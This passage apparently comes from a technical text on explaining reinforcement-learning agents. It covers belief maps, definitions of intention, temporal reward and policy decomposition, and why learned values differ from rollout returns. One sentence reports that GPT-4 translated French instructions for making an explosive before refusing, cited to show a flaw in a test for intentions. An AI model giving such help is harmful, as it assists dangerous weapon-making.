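A more serious limitation is that the theorem withholds information that people often have. Someone who knows the policy and the transition probabilities $T$ can calculate the future visits without any record of training. The probability of going from one state and action to the next pair is

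$$P_\pi\big[(s,a),(s',a')\big] = T(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s'),$$

and the expected discounted visits to every pair are then the entries of

$$M_\pi = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $M_\pi$ corresponds to one starting state and action. The sum exists if $\gamma$ is below 1 or if every episode is certain to end. In the three-state example, knowing where A leads is enough. When a problem is too large for the matrix, rollouts estimate the same row by counting.

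So a calculation done after training can explain what will follow from the action. It can't recover what the agent learned to expect, because the agent learned from individual transitions and never saw the $T$ that the person supplies. For the simulator in which three crossings in ten fail, the calculation gives 0.7 visits to the far bank and 0.3 to the river. These yield a value of 1, which doesn't explain the agent's learned value of 7.

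Even a perfect copy of the training environment would not be enough to explain a learned value. A robot that crosses a bridge with a failure rate of one in ten has about one chance in eight of making 20 safe crossings in a row. If training stopped after such a run, the robot's learned value would be approaching 10, while the calculation would still give the river a weight of 0.1. The calculation would describe the bridge correctly but misrepresent the robot's estimate. A Q-value also depends on the order of the transitions, the step size and the errors in other estimates, and a person can rarely reconstruct them all.

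*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a later method that explains an agent after training and treats it as a black box. The method builds a model from partial observations of the agent's actions and the states around it, then uses the model to answer questions such as "what do you want to do now?" One possible answer is that the agent wants to deliver soup. This does not contradict Yau and colleagues, because the method ascribes an aim that fits the behaviour and does not recover the experience behind a learned value. It would produce the same graph for the two robots that value the road at 6 and at −50.

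### Recording the visits during training

If the information disappears when the program adds the rewards together, one remedy is to store the visits before adding them. Yau and colleagues do this with a second table, the belief map. For each state and action, $H(s,a)$ is a whole table of discounted expected visits, with an entry for every state and action that could follow. The program updates it at the same moment as the Q-value and from the same transition:

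$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a^*) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The action $a^*$ has the largest Q-value in the next state, and $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The update replaces the reward in the Q-learning rule with a count of one visit. For Monte Carlo learning, the target is the discounted count of all visits in the completed episode.

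The delivery robot's task needs an extra step for its belief map to be useful. Crossing now takes the robot from the fork to either the far bank, where a final step earns +10, or the river, where a final step earns −20. With no discounting, the bridge is still worth 7. Suppose the values and maps for the final steps have settled, and the map for the bridge has weights of 0.9 for the far bank and 0.1 for the river. If the robot then crosses and fails, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights move a tenth of the way towards 0 and 1, to 0.81 and 0.19. Multiplying by the rewards gives 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 20 = 4.3, the same value the ordinary Q-learning update gives. A success would have moved the weights to 0.91 and 0.09 and the value to 7.3.

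This agreement is no accident. Let $R$ be the table of rewards, and let $H(s,a)\cdot R$ mean that each visit weight is multiplied by its reward and the products are added. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that

$$Q(s,a) = H(s,a)\cdot R$$

for every state and action after every update.

1. Before training, all entries in both tables are zero, so both sides are zero.
2. Assume that the equation holds for every state and action after $n$ updates. The next update changes only the entries for the state and action just taken, so the equation still holds everywhere else.
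3. For the changed entry, multiply the belief-map update by $R$. The new value of $H(s_t,a_t)\cdot R$ is

$$H(s_t,a_t)\cdot R + \alpha\left[\,\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}\cdot R + \gamma\, H(s_{t+1},a^*)\cdot R - H(s_t,a_t)\cdot R\right].$$

4. The product $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}\cdot R$ is the reward $r_{t+1}$. By assumption, the other products are the old Q-values. Substituting them gives the right-hand side of the Q-learning update, so the equation holds after $n+1$ updates.

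The printed proof drops a factor of $\gamma$ in its third line, but this is a slip and the result stands.

The proof does not require the Q-values to be correct. The equation holds from the start of training, and it holds for an agent that learned from misleading data. A mistaken Q-value comes with an equally mistaken belief map, which is useful as an explanation because it shows the error as events a person can recognise. If the robot's value of 7 came from the congested bridge, the map would show slow crossings and no river.

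Belief maps are mathematically similar to the successor representation, a table of discounted future state visits that Peter Dayan described in 1993. The matrix $M_\pi$ above is a successor representation for states and actions, and someone could learn one for a finished policy at any time. A belief map is more closely tied to the Q-values because it is learned from the same transitions, with the same step sizes and choices of $a^*$. A successor representation learned later from fresh data would lack that shared history and would converge towards the true visits.

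### When the equation fails

The proof holds only if both tables start at zero. Designers sometimes start Q-values high so that the agent tries everything at least once. If the bridge's Q-value starts at 5, that 5 didn't come from any visit, so a belief map that starts at zero can't account for it. The unexplained part shrinks with each update. With a step size of 0.1, about a third of it remains after ten updates, ignoring errors that enter through the next state. The value of a rarely tried action can therefore still come mostly from its starting value.

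The rewards must also depend only on the state and action. In the original version of the bridge example, choosing the bridge at the fork earns either +10 or −20, so there is no single reward by which to multiply the map's one entry for "fork, bridge". The example therefore needed separate states for the bank and the river. If a designer can't split the states this way, the map could count each combination of state, action and next state, provided that the combination determines the reward.

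Deep networks remove the guarantee, because each update also changes the outputs for other states. The Q-value network and the belief-map network have different outputs and different errors, so an update can affect other states differently in each. After many updates, the predicted visits multiplied by the rewards may no longer match the predicted value. One can still measure the mismatch at any state and action. If the Q-value is 7, a map that accounts for 6.8 is probably a fair description of what the value is based on, but a map that accounts for 2 is not. Close agreement is still weaker evidence than the equation for the tabular case, because a wrong set of visits can also add up to 6.8.

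The other obstacle is the size of the belief map. The taxi exercise that Yau and colleagues use has 500 states and six actions in its standard form, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries. A full belief map has 3,000 entries for each of those, or nine million in total. A game whose states are images would need a compressed description of those states before anyone could store or look at the expected visits.

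### A card game and a taxi

The clearest experiment uses blackjack, where a player draws cards to get as close as possible to 21 without going over, or "going bust". In the example, the player's cards add up to 7 and the dealer shows a 5. One agent had learned only from a small, fixed buffer of recorded play. Its belief map shows that it expected to go bust, and it stops drawing cards too soon.

One card can raise a hand of 7 to at most 18, with an ace counted as 11, so it cannot make the player go bust. A player who drew one card and then stuck would never do worse than one who stuck on 7. Expecting to go bust is therefore a poor reason to stick. This expectation would be hard to detect from rollouts. The agent sticks on 7, so its unforced rollouts end without a bust, and a rollout with one forced draw shows a harmless card. The belief map is more informative because it includes what the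 agent expects to happen if it draws, even though it avoids drawing.

The taxi has to collect a passenger on a small grid and drive to a destination. The belief maps trace the squares that the agent expected to cross, and comparing the maps for two choices shows where the expected routes differ. This is a contrast in the sense of the previous section, with learned visits in place of simulated ones. The main text gives a discount factor of 1 and the supplement gives 0.9, which changes what the shading means. With a factor of 1, an entry is the expected number of visits. With 0.9, a visit ten steps ahead counts only about 0.35, so a faint square may represent a certain visit far ahead or an unlikely visit soon. The submitted paper also described a bias in the routes of an agent that used a neural network, but the same reviewer could not find it in the figure.

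That reviewer mainly asked what belief maps add to simply running the agent forward, which is easy to do. The maps can add something only because the agent's learned picture may differ from the real environment. The reviewer accepted that such cases can be engineered and suspected that they also occur in practice, but wanted more experiments. The summary of the reviews of Yau and colleagues also describes the mismatch as a major assumption, which the paper should have stated early and shown to hold in the real world. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, since a small fixed buffer deliberately handicaps the agent. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the maps from a neural network were blurred and showed little that was surprising. There is a large literature on whether learned values go wrong outside such demonstrations, and the belief maps don't settle that question.

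Another reviewer asked how anyone could check that a belief map reveals what the agent intends. The reviewer suggested building an agent whose intention is known in advance, or using the map to change the agent's behaviour. The consistency proof does not help here, because it shows that the visits in the map account for the learned value but not which of those visits the agent acted to bring about.

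### Expected outcomes and intended outcomes

Yau and colleagues describe their explanations as "intended outcomes". But in the ordinary sense of the word, people do not intend everything they expect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, but he does not intend to destroy the car, because that is not part of his reason for setting the fire.

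The test assumes that a different action would also be certain to bring about the outcome, and changes nothing else. If that makes the other action just as good as the one the agent chose, the agent intended the outcome. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as attractive as burning it, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

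A belief map for Bob would give the payment and the wrecked car similar weight, since he expects both. Multiplying each visit by its reward would keep the payment and remove the car, because only the payment contributes to the value, but it can also remove outcomes the agent intends. Ward and colleagues also describe a robot that must get beans and operate a machine to fetch coffee. If these steps earn no reward of their own, as may be the case, a reward-weighted map would leave them out. Yet the robot intends them, because it would skip getting the beans if they were already there. Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what it would do if that outcome were guaranteed, and expected visits don't contain that information, even when weighted by reward.

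Two refinements deal with harder cases. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, look good and pay less tax, and none of these benefits would be enough on its own. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be intended together, but the set must be as small as possible, which excludes the newsletter she also starts to receive. The second refinement deals with chance. Suppose a spy signals submarines to head towards a minefield. The spy intends them to go there if they follow the signal, but not if the signal fails to arrive and they happen to choose that direction. Similarly, an agent that takes a risk when crossing a bridge expects some failures but does not cross in order to fail.

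The definition has two forms. In one, the outcomes and their probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. In the other, an observer guarantees the outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two forms agree if the agent would choose an optimal policy after every such change to the environment and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better.

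Researchers have applied the observer's test to agents trained by others in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed directly in front of such an agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. During ordinary training, the first agent reached a coin at the end of every successful run, and a belief map would have shown the coin as a near certainty. Anyone relying on the map alone would be misled, because this agent expected to get the coin but, by the same test, did not intend to.

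The test has its own weaknesses. Ward and colleagues admit that checking every smaller set of outcomes is infeasible in practice. They also report a case where the test misleads. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how, although the added sentence may simply have made the danger more obvious. If a delivery robot with a fixed Q-table has no sensor for the guarantee, its behavior won't change in response, so the test will find no intentions. The observer would have to retrain the robot in the changed environment, which would produce a different robot.

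A belief map shows which events account for the learned value, but not whether the robot acted for the sake of one of them. That claim would require showing that the robot's choice would change if that event were guaranteed. "Expected" is therefore the safer word for the rest of the comparison with rollouts.

### When the agent expected its rewards

A belief map adds up visits across time, so it cannot show whether an entry of 0.8 means a likely visit soon or a certain one later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition, which has the agent's network predict each of the next $N$ rewards separately, plus one number for all the rewards after that. These predictions show when the agent expects rewards, but not where it expects to go.

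Their introductory example is a drone with two routes. One has four coins worth 1 point each, and the other has a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the learned values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. The difference looks small and gives no hint of its cause. The decomposed predictions are

$$(0,\ 0.95,\ 0.90,\ 0.86,\ 0.81)\quad\text{for the coins and}\quad(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 3.26)\quad\text{for the chest}.$$

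Both routes bring 4 points in the end. The drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

To learn such a vector, the agent compares each element with its own target. Write $q_0,\dots,q_{N-1}$ for the separate rewards, each already discounted, and $q_N$ for the remainder. After a step with reward $r$ into state $s'$, where $a'$ is the best next action, the target is

$$\big(r,\ \gamma q_0(s',a'),\ \dots,\ \gamma q_{N-2}(s',a'),\ \gamma[q_{N-1}(s',a')+q_N(s',a')]\big).$$

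The predicted first reward from the next state becomes the predicted second reward from the current state, and later predictions shift by one place in the same way. The last two elements merge into one so that the vector keeps its length. The sum of the elements is the Q-value, and the agent chooses the action with the largest sum.

Towers and colleagues tried training only the sum in the usual way, but the elements did not converge to the right rewards. The reason is again value ambiguity. A network whose total matches the target of 3.52 has no error to correct, however it divides that total among the elements, so each element needs its own target to learn the right reward.

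Unlike a belief map, the vector is part of the mechanism that chooses the action, so there is no separate estimate that could diverge from it. The method therefore shows the rewards the agent expects, which may differ from the rewards it will receive. Where every reward is either 0 or 1, each expected reward (with the discount removed) can be read as the agent's estimated probability of scoring at that step. This estimate is learned and could be far too confident.

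Towers and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games. They trained new networks to imitate existing agents, first on stored play and then on four million further steps. With 25 predicted rewards, the new agents' average scores were slightly higher than the originals': 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. The new agents processed about 10 per cent fewer steps per second. For the explanations, the researchers used 40 predicted rewards. Over longer periods, one prediction can cover several steps, which keeps the vector of predictions short but loses exact timing.

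In a Space Invaders scene, the predictions show a likely reward every eight or nine steps, with sharp peaks at first and wider ones further ahead. In Breakout, the peaks come about 15 steps apart. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the researchers compared firing at once with doing nothing. The predicted reward comes a little earlier with firing, and the two predictions then become the same. Q-values alone would show a small preference for firing, but not that the only reason for it is the difference in timing.

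The decomposition is faithful to what the retrained agent expects, but the original agent may have expected something different. The two agents' scores are close, and Towers and colleagues checked that their Q-values are too. But Yau and colleagues argue that equal values don't guarantee equal expectations, so the original may have learned the same number from a different stream of rewards. Anyone who wants to explain a robot already at work would have to replace it with the retrained version or accept a guess about the old one.

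The output also shows when a reward should come and how large it is, but not what earns it. At the fork, the vector would be (0, 7) for the bridge and (6, 0) for the road, or (0, 6) if the road also took two steps, and nothing in the 7 would indicate the river. This may partly explain why participants in the later Ms. Pac-Man study did much better with a video than with a chart of expected rewards, which came from this kind of estimator.

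### Predicting events for a finished policy

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, bring the events back and keep the timing. For a policy $\pi$ and a first action $a$, their method estimates the probability that a chosen event, such as refuelling, happens at each future step $h$:

$$E_h^\pi(s,a) = \Pr(\text{event at step } h \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi).$$

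Step 0 is the present. A person chooses the events in advance, so the explanation is in human terms from the start. If each event has a known reward, multiplying it by the event's probability at each step gives the expected reward from that event at that step.

Learning these probabilities directly would require recordings in which the policy chose every action after the first. A policy that always takes the same route yields few recordings of anything else. Ruggeri and colleagues instead learn how often the event should occur within the first $h$ steps. Call this $F_h(s,a)$, with $F_0 = 0$. After each transition, the update moves $F_h(s_t,a_t)$ towards

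$$e_t + \gamma F_{h-1}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1}\sim\pi(\cdot|s_{t+1}),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 if not. The next action in the formula comes from the policy under study, whatever the taxi did in the recording, and so exploratory data will do. Each $F_h$ learns from the estimate for a horizon one step shorter, never from itself. In a table, this allows a proof of convergence one horizon at a time, as long as the data keep covering every state and action and the step sizes shrink suitably.

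The probability for a single step is then a difference:

$$E_h^\pi(s,a) = \frac{F_{h+1}(s,a)-F_h(s,a)}{\gamma^h}.$$

Suppose a taxi is four moves from its passenger and each move fails with probability 0.1. It can't collect the passenger during the first four steps, so $F_4 = 0$. It collects the passenger within five steps if all four moves succeed, so $F_5 = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. With $\gamma = 1$ and steps counted from 0, the probability of a pickup at step 4 is $F_5 - F_4 \approx 0.66$. If one move fails on the way, the pickup happens at step 5, which has a probability of about 0.26. (Two formulas in the paper number the horizons differently by one step; this example uses the same numbering throughout.)

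The experiment adds fuel and traffic to the taxi exercise. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and one move in ten leaves the taxi stuck in traffic but still uses the fuel. The taxi earns 10 for collecting the passenger and 20 for the delivery. It loses 1 for each move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. Ruggeri and colleagues used Q-learning to train a nearly optimal policy over half a million steps. They then trained a separate explainer for each of six events, with five million steps and a horizon of 30.

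The predicted events reveal a threshold in the taxi's policy between 9 and 10 units of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi is predicted to collect the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and deliver at about steps 9 to 10, mostly without refuelling. With 9 units, it probably refuels somewhere between steps 4 and 12, collects the passenger from step 18 on and delivers from about step 23. The predictions also show that, even with 10 units, the policy turns towards the petrol station if traffic delays the taxi early on.

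In another state, the researchers compared going south, which the policy chose, with going east. Going south leads to a quick pickup and delivery, but the taxi has a probability of about one half of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east, the predictions include a detour to refuel and a similar risk of running out, so the trip would be longer without being much safer.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared these probabilities with exact ones, which can be calculated because the grid is small. They did this for every state met in 10,000 episodes and repeated the evaluation ten times. They report the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, and the largest single error. The figures below are averages over the ten repetitions.

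| Event | Mean squared error, policy's action | Mean squared error, other actions | Largest error, policy's action | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.00019 | 0.00011 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.00010 | 0.00009 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.00004 | 0.00016 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.000004 | 0.000007 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.00025 | 0.00024 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
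| Move | 0.00049 | 0.00059 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The researchers conclude that the explanations are reliable and trustworthy. The mean squared errors support this for the typical prediction, since even the largest, about 0.0006, corresponds to a probability that is off by roughly 0.024. But the average includes many easy cases, so the error for a rare event can be very low even if the explainer has learned nothing. If running out of fuel had a probability of 1 per cent everywhere, a program that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of 0.0001.

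When a person asks about one action in one state, the error can reach 0.78, which could make a nearly certain move look unlikely. The worst errors are mostly for actions that the policy does not choose, which are the actions a contrastive question is about. Ruggeri and colleagues also noticed that the errors are mainly underestimates, because every $F_h$ starts at zero and a low estimate for a short horizon lowers the estimates for longer ones. They calculate the probability that the episode has already ended by subtracting the other probabilities from 1, so the result includes any probability the estimates missed. They label it "terminated/unknown" in the figures.

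Although this method learns its estimates, they predict actual outcomes in the environment that supplied its data, not what the agent expected. The explainers train on new transitions after the policy is finished. If the delivery robot's 7 came from a sturdier bridge than the present one, explainers trained on the present bridge would approach a failure probability of 0.3, as rollouts do, and would not reflect the 7.

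Temporal Policy Decomposition is therefore an alternative to rollouts more than to belief maps. If a simulator can start from the state in question, a person can run 1,000 forced rollouts and count how often each event occurs at each step. The standard error of each frequency is at most 0.016, in any state and for any action. Temporal Policy Decomposition becomes useful when nobody can reset the environment, or when people will ask about so many states that running new rollouts for each would take too long.

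## What is compared, and how much chance explains

The delivery robot's learned value for the bridge is 7, and the rollouts average 1. Training may have gone wrong, the bridge may have changed, the simulator may be inaccurate, or the team may have had an unlucky batch of rollouts. Before looking into any of this, the team should check that both numbers measure the same thing, because they often don't, and then the value gap has nothing to do with the agent.

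### Discounts, time limits and clipped rewards

Take an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, without end, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A rollout that stops after 100 steps has a discounted return of only

$$\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} \approx 63.4,$$

so the value gap is 36.6 even if the agent has learned perfectly. If the person adding up the rewards also forgets the discount, the same rollout scores exactly 100. The two mistakes cancel, and the numbers agree for no good reason.

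When rewards lie between −1 and 1, 36.6 is also the most that a cut at 100 steps can hide. Ruggeri and colleagues give the general bound as $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ for a horizon of $H$ steps. One can turn this bound around to find how long a rollout needs to be, as Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, do for simulated robots. They train a critic on the returns of rollouts, and some of their simulators stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size and the error may be at most $\tau$, the simulation has to continue past the usual limit for

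$$\frac{\ln\big(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\big)}{\ln \gamma}$$

steps, rounded up. For a single rollout from a single state, the same formula gives the total length. In the example above, an error of at most 1 requires 459 steps, and an error of at most 0.1 requires 688.

Whether a longer rollout is the right remedy depends on why the episode stops. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes termination, where the state itself ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out. After termination the agent can earn no more reward, so the remaining value is 0, but after truncation it could have carried on, so the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward it would have earned. A racing car that learns from truncated episodes will therefore drive as if the race continued. If the race does end there, the short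 rollout is correct and the learned value is too high.

A real time limit causes a further problem if the agent isn't told how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole for 1,000 steps. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned that the expected return falls as the end approaches, while a standard agent learned one constant value. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is almost 100 at the start and 9.6 with ten steps left. If the constant value were the plain average over the episode, about 90, rollouts from the same pole position would make it look ten points too low early on and 80 points too high near the end.

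Bootstrapping can even include unreachable rewards in a learned value. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent moves around a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that cannot observe the time remaining learns a value of 49 for the cells next to the larger goal, and bootstrapping then spreads this value to cells further away. According to their formula, a cell four moves from that goal gets a value of about 12. No run from there can reach the goal in time, and three steps towards it return about −3. The difference is a real learning error, which a rollout of the correct length reveals.

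The rewards may also differ. DQN, the deep Q-learning agent that learned to play many Atari games, clips rewards, treating every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points but counts as 1. DQN's learned values therefore reflect how often rewards come more than how large they are. Clipping can also change what the agent does. With clipped rewards, the bridge is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and the road is worth 1, so the robot would take the road.

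A value learned from clipped rewards can't be converted back into points. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100, which are indistinguishable after clipping. The fair comparison is to clip the rewards in the rollouts as well.

Other ways of rescaling are easier to undo. Van Hasselt and colleagues propose a method in which the network learns a normalised output, and multiplying by a known scale and adding a known shift recovers the value. Several large Atari agents instead learn squashed values, among them Agent57, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The usual squashing function is

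$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right)+\varepsilon z,$$

which turns 99 into 9 if we ignore the small last term. Applying the inverse function recovers the return exactly when there is no chance involved. On the bridge it does not, because the agent squashes each outcome before averaging. The outcomes +10 and −20 become 2.32 and −3.58, and their average, 1.73, converts back to 6.43 when the true value is 7. A perfectly trained agent of this kind would still show a gap of about half a point.

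### Five differences that add up to the gap

Once both numbers use the same rewards, discount factor and horizon, the value gap can still have several sources. To separate them, write $\hat Q$ for the learned value and $\bar G$ for the mean of $K$ rollouts. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy whose value training estimated and $\pi$ the policy the agent follows in use. The training environment is $M_0$, the environment of use is $M$, and the simulator is $\tilde M$. With $Q^{\pi}_{M}$ as the true value of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, all for the same state and action,

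$$\begin{aligned}
\hat Q - \bar G ={}& \big(\hat Q - Q^{\pi_0}_{M_0}\big) + \big(Q^{\pi_0}_{M_0} - Q^{\pi}_{M_0}\big) + \big(Q^{\pi}_{M_0} - Q^{\pi}_{M}\big)\\
&+ \big(Q^{\pi}_{M} - Q^{\pi}_{\tilde M}\big) + \big(Q^{\pi}_{\tilde M} - \bar G\big).
\end{aligned}$$

| Term, in order | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Learning error | A lucky run of safe crossings in training left the estimate near 10 for a bridge worth 7. |
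| Change of policy | Training estimated the value of always choosing the best route, but the robot in use sometimes picks one at random. |
| Change of environment | The training bridge failed one time in ten, and the real one fails one time in five. |
| Simulator error | The real bridge fails one time in five, and the simulated one fails three times in ten. |
| Sampling error | A batch of ten rollouts happens to contain no failures. |

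The robot's gap of 6 could arise from the failure rates in the table. The training bridge is worth 7, the real bridge 4 and the simulated bridge 1. If the robot learned the training bridge's value correctly and the rollouts average exactly 1, the five terms are 0, 0, 3, 3 and 0. Half of the gap then comes from a change in the world and half from a bad simulator.

The equation is an identity. Each of the four true values is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is correct whatever they are, and we can't learn from it how agents behave. It is useful because its five terms list the possible sources of the gap. At first the team knows only the learned value and the rollout mean, and infinitely many combinations of the five terms add up to a gap of 6.

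The terms can also cancel, so a small value gap doesn't show that either the learned value or the rollout average is right. Suppose the bridge has always failed one time in five, making its true value 4, but a lucky stretch of training left the robot with a learned value of 7. The simulator's designers made the bridge fail only one time in ten, so the rollouts also average 7. The value gap is zero, although both numbers are three points too high.

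The size of a term can depend on the order in which we make the changes. Suppose that at the depot, training estimated the value of a policy that always takes the bridge, but the robot in use tosses a coin at the fork, and the bridge is worth 7 in training but only 4 in reality. Changing the policy first lowers the value from 7 to 6.5, and changing the bridge then lowers it to 5. If we change the bridge first, the value falls to 4, and the coin toss raises it to 5. The total drop is 2 either way, but the policy change contributes +0.5 to it in one order and −1 in the other. Saying that "a quarter of the gap is due to the policy" therefore only makes sense with a fixed order. Monte Carlo averages include returns from many successive policies, so for them we can take the last policy as $\pi_0$ and count the effect of the earlier ones as learning error.

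### How many rollouts are enough

Sampling error is the only one of the five that more rollouts reduce. On the training bridge, the true value is 7, but each crossing returns either +10 or −20, so it misses by 3 or by 27. The variance is 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27² = 81, so the standard deviation is 9 and the standard error of the mean over $K$ rollouts is $9/\sqrt{K}$.

With 100 rollouts, the standard error is 0.9, which is too large to show reliably that the bridge is better than the road, since their true values differ by only 1. With 324 rollouts, the standard error falls to 0.5, so the difference is two standard errors. Halving the standard error to 0.25 would take 1,296 rollouts.

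The simulated bridge fails more often, so its returns vary more, with a standard deviation of about 13.7. If the team ran 100 rollouts, the standard error is about 1.4. A gap of 6 is more than four times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only ten rollouts, the team could not have ruled out chance, because a bridge that fails one time in ten still produces three or more failures in about 7 per cent of such batches.

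These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Some simulators include the state of their random number generator in each snapshot. Restoring the snapshot then replays the same crossing every time, so the team would learn no more from 1,000 rollouts than from one.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with. If the bridge fails one time in 1,000 and each failure reduces the return by 5,000, its true value is about 5 and the road is the better choice. Yet about nine out of ten batches of 100 rollouts contain no failure. In those batches every run returns 10, so the standard error calculated from the data is 0 even though the mean is about 5 too high. A batch of 100 runs without a failure supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of batches.

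*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports this problem with trained agents in simulated driving and humanoid control. Plain rollouts could miss catastrophic failures entirely, and sometimes did not find them reliably even with as much computing power as training had used. The paper's alternative, a search for situations in which the agent is likely to fail, guided by data from training, found failures and estimated their rates many times faster. Anyone who uses such a search to estimate a true value has to correct for having picked the hard cases, or the mean return will be far too low.

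A small standard error also doesn't show that the simulator has the right failure rate. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the spread of returns under given dynamics from uncertainty about the value itself. If the team can't tell whether the real bridge fails 10 or 30 per cent of the time, the bridge's value could be 7 or 1. A million rollouts at either rate will give a very precise mean but won't show which rate is correct.

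### Why the most probable path misleads

Some methods show a single path instead of sampling. Van der Waa and colleagues, for example, propose following the most probable transition at each step. This can make a sound decision look like a mistake. Suppose a failure on the bridge gives a reward of −40, so the bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 and the road is still worth 6. A well-trained robot takes the road, and a customer asks why it avoids the bridge. The explanation shows a safe crossing with a reward of 10 for the bridge and a reward of 6 for the road, because it leaves out the 10% chance of failure.

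The most probable path becomes less representative as it gets longer. If the robot crosses the original bridge 20 times in a day, the most probable sequence is 20 safe crossings, but its probability is only 12 per cent, and an average day has two failures.

Choosing the most likely transition at each step doesn't always produce the most likely path. Suppose a gust of wind sends a drone left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. On the left it could land in any of ten equally likely places, and on the right there is only one. The step-by-step method goes left and produces a path with probability 0.06, although the path to the right has probability 0.4.

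The result also depends on how finely the simulator divides outcomes. Suppose it separates safe crossings into ten kinds by the position of the wheels, each with a probability of 0.09. Failure, at 0.1, would then be the most probable outcome, and the explanation would show the robot in the river, although the bridge has not changed.

The same difficulty arises in planning. FF-Replan is a planner that treats each uncertain action as if it had one definite outcome, follows the resulting plan until something goes wrong, and then plans again. In the tests in *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014), it did significantly worse than planners that take the probabilities into account. Restricting it to the most probable outcomes did not solve the problem, because there were often two or three outcomes with similar probabilities, and sometimes the expected outcome was split into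 several that differed only in irrelevant details. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. FF-Replan generally sends the robot to the desk and then back to the kitchen if the cup isn't there, when it could have checked the table on the way. An explanation that also assumes one outcome per action leaves out the same information, so it could not show why a better robot stopped in the kitchen first.

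A distribution of outcomes avoids these problems. The statement "Of 100 crossings, 90 earn 10 and ten lose 40, an average of 5" explains why the road is better, and it stays the same however many kinds of safe crossing the simulator distinguishes. A distribution also separates the bridge that sometimes fails from the one that is sometimes congested, though both have a value of 7. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could construct a Markov chain instead of a single path. The chain would keep all the outcomes and their probabilities.

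An agent can learn such a distribution directly. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, replace the usual value with the random return $Z$, whose mean is the value. It obeys a similar recursive equation,

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A'),$$

where the sign $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The equation describes the randomness of the outcomes and does not measure how uncertain the agent is about its environment. For a fixed policy, repeated updates converge to the correct distribution. When the agent is also improving its policy, Bellemare and colleagues show that the mean converges but the distribution may not. If the road and the bridge were both worth 7, for instance, the estimate for the depot could switch back and forth between a certain 7 and a mixture of 10 and −20. Rollouts of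 the finished policy don't have this instability, because the policy no longer changes.

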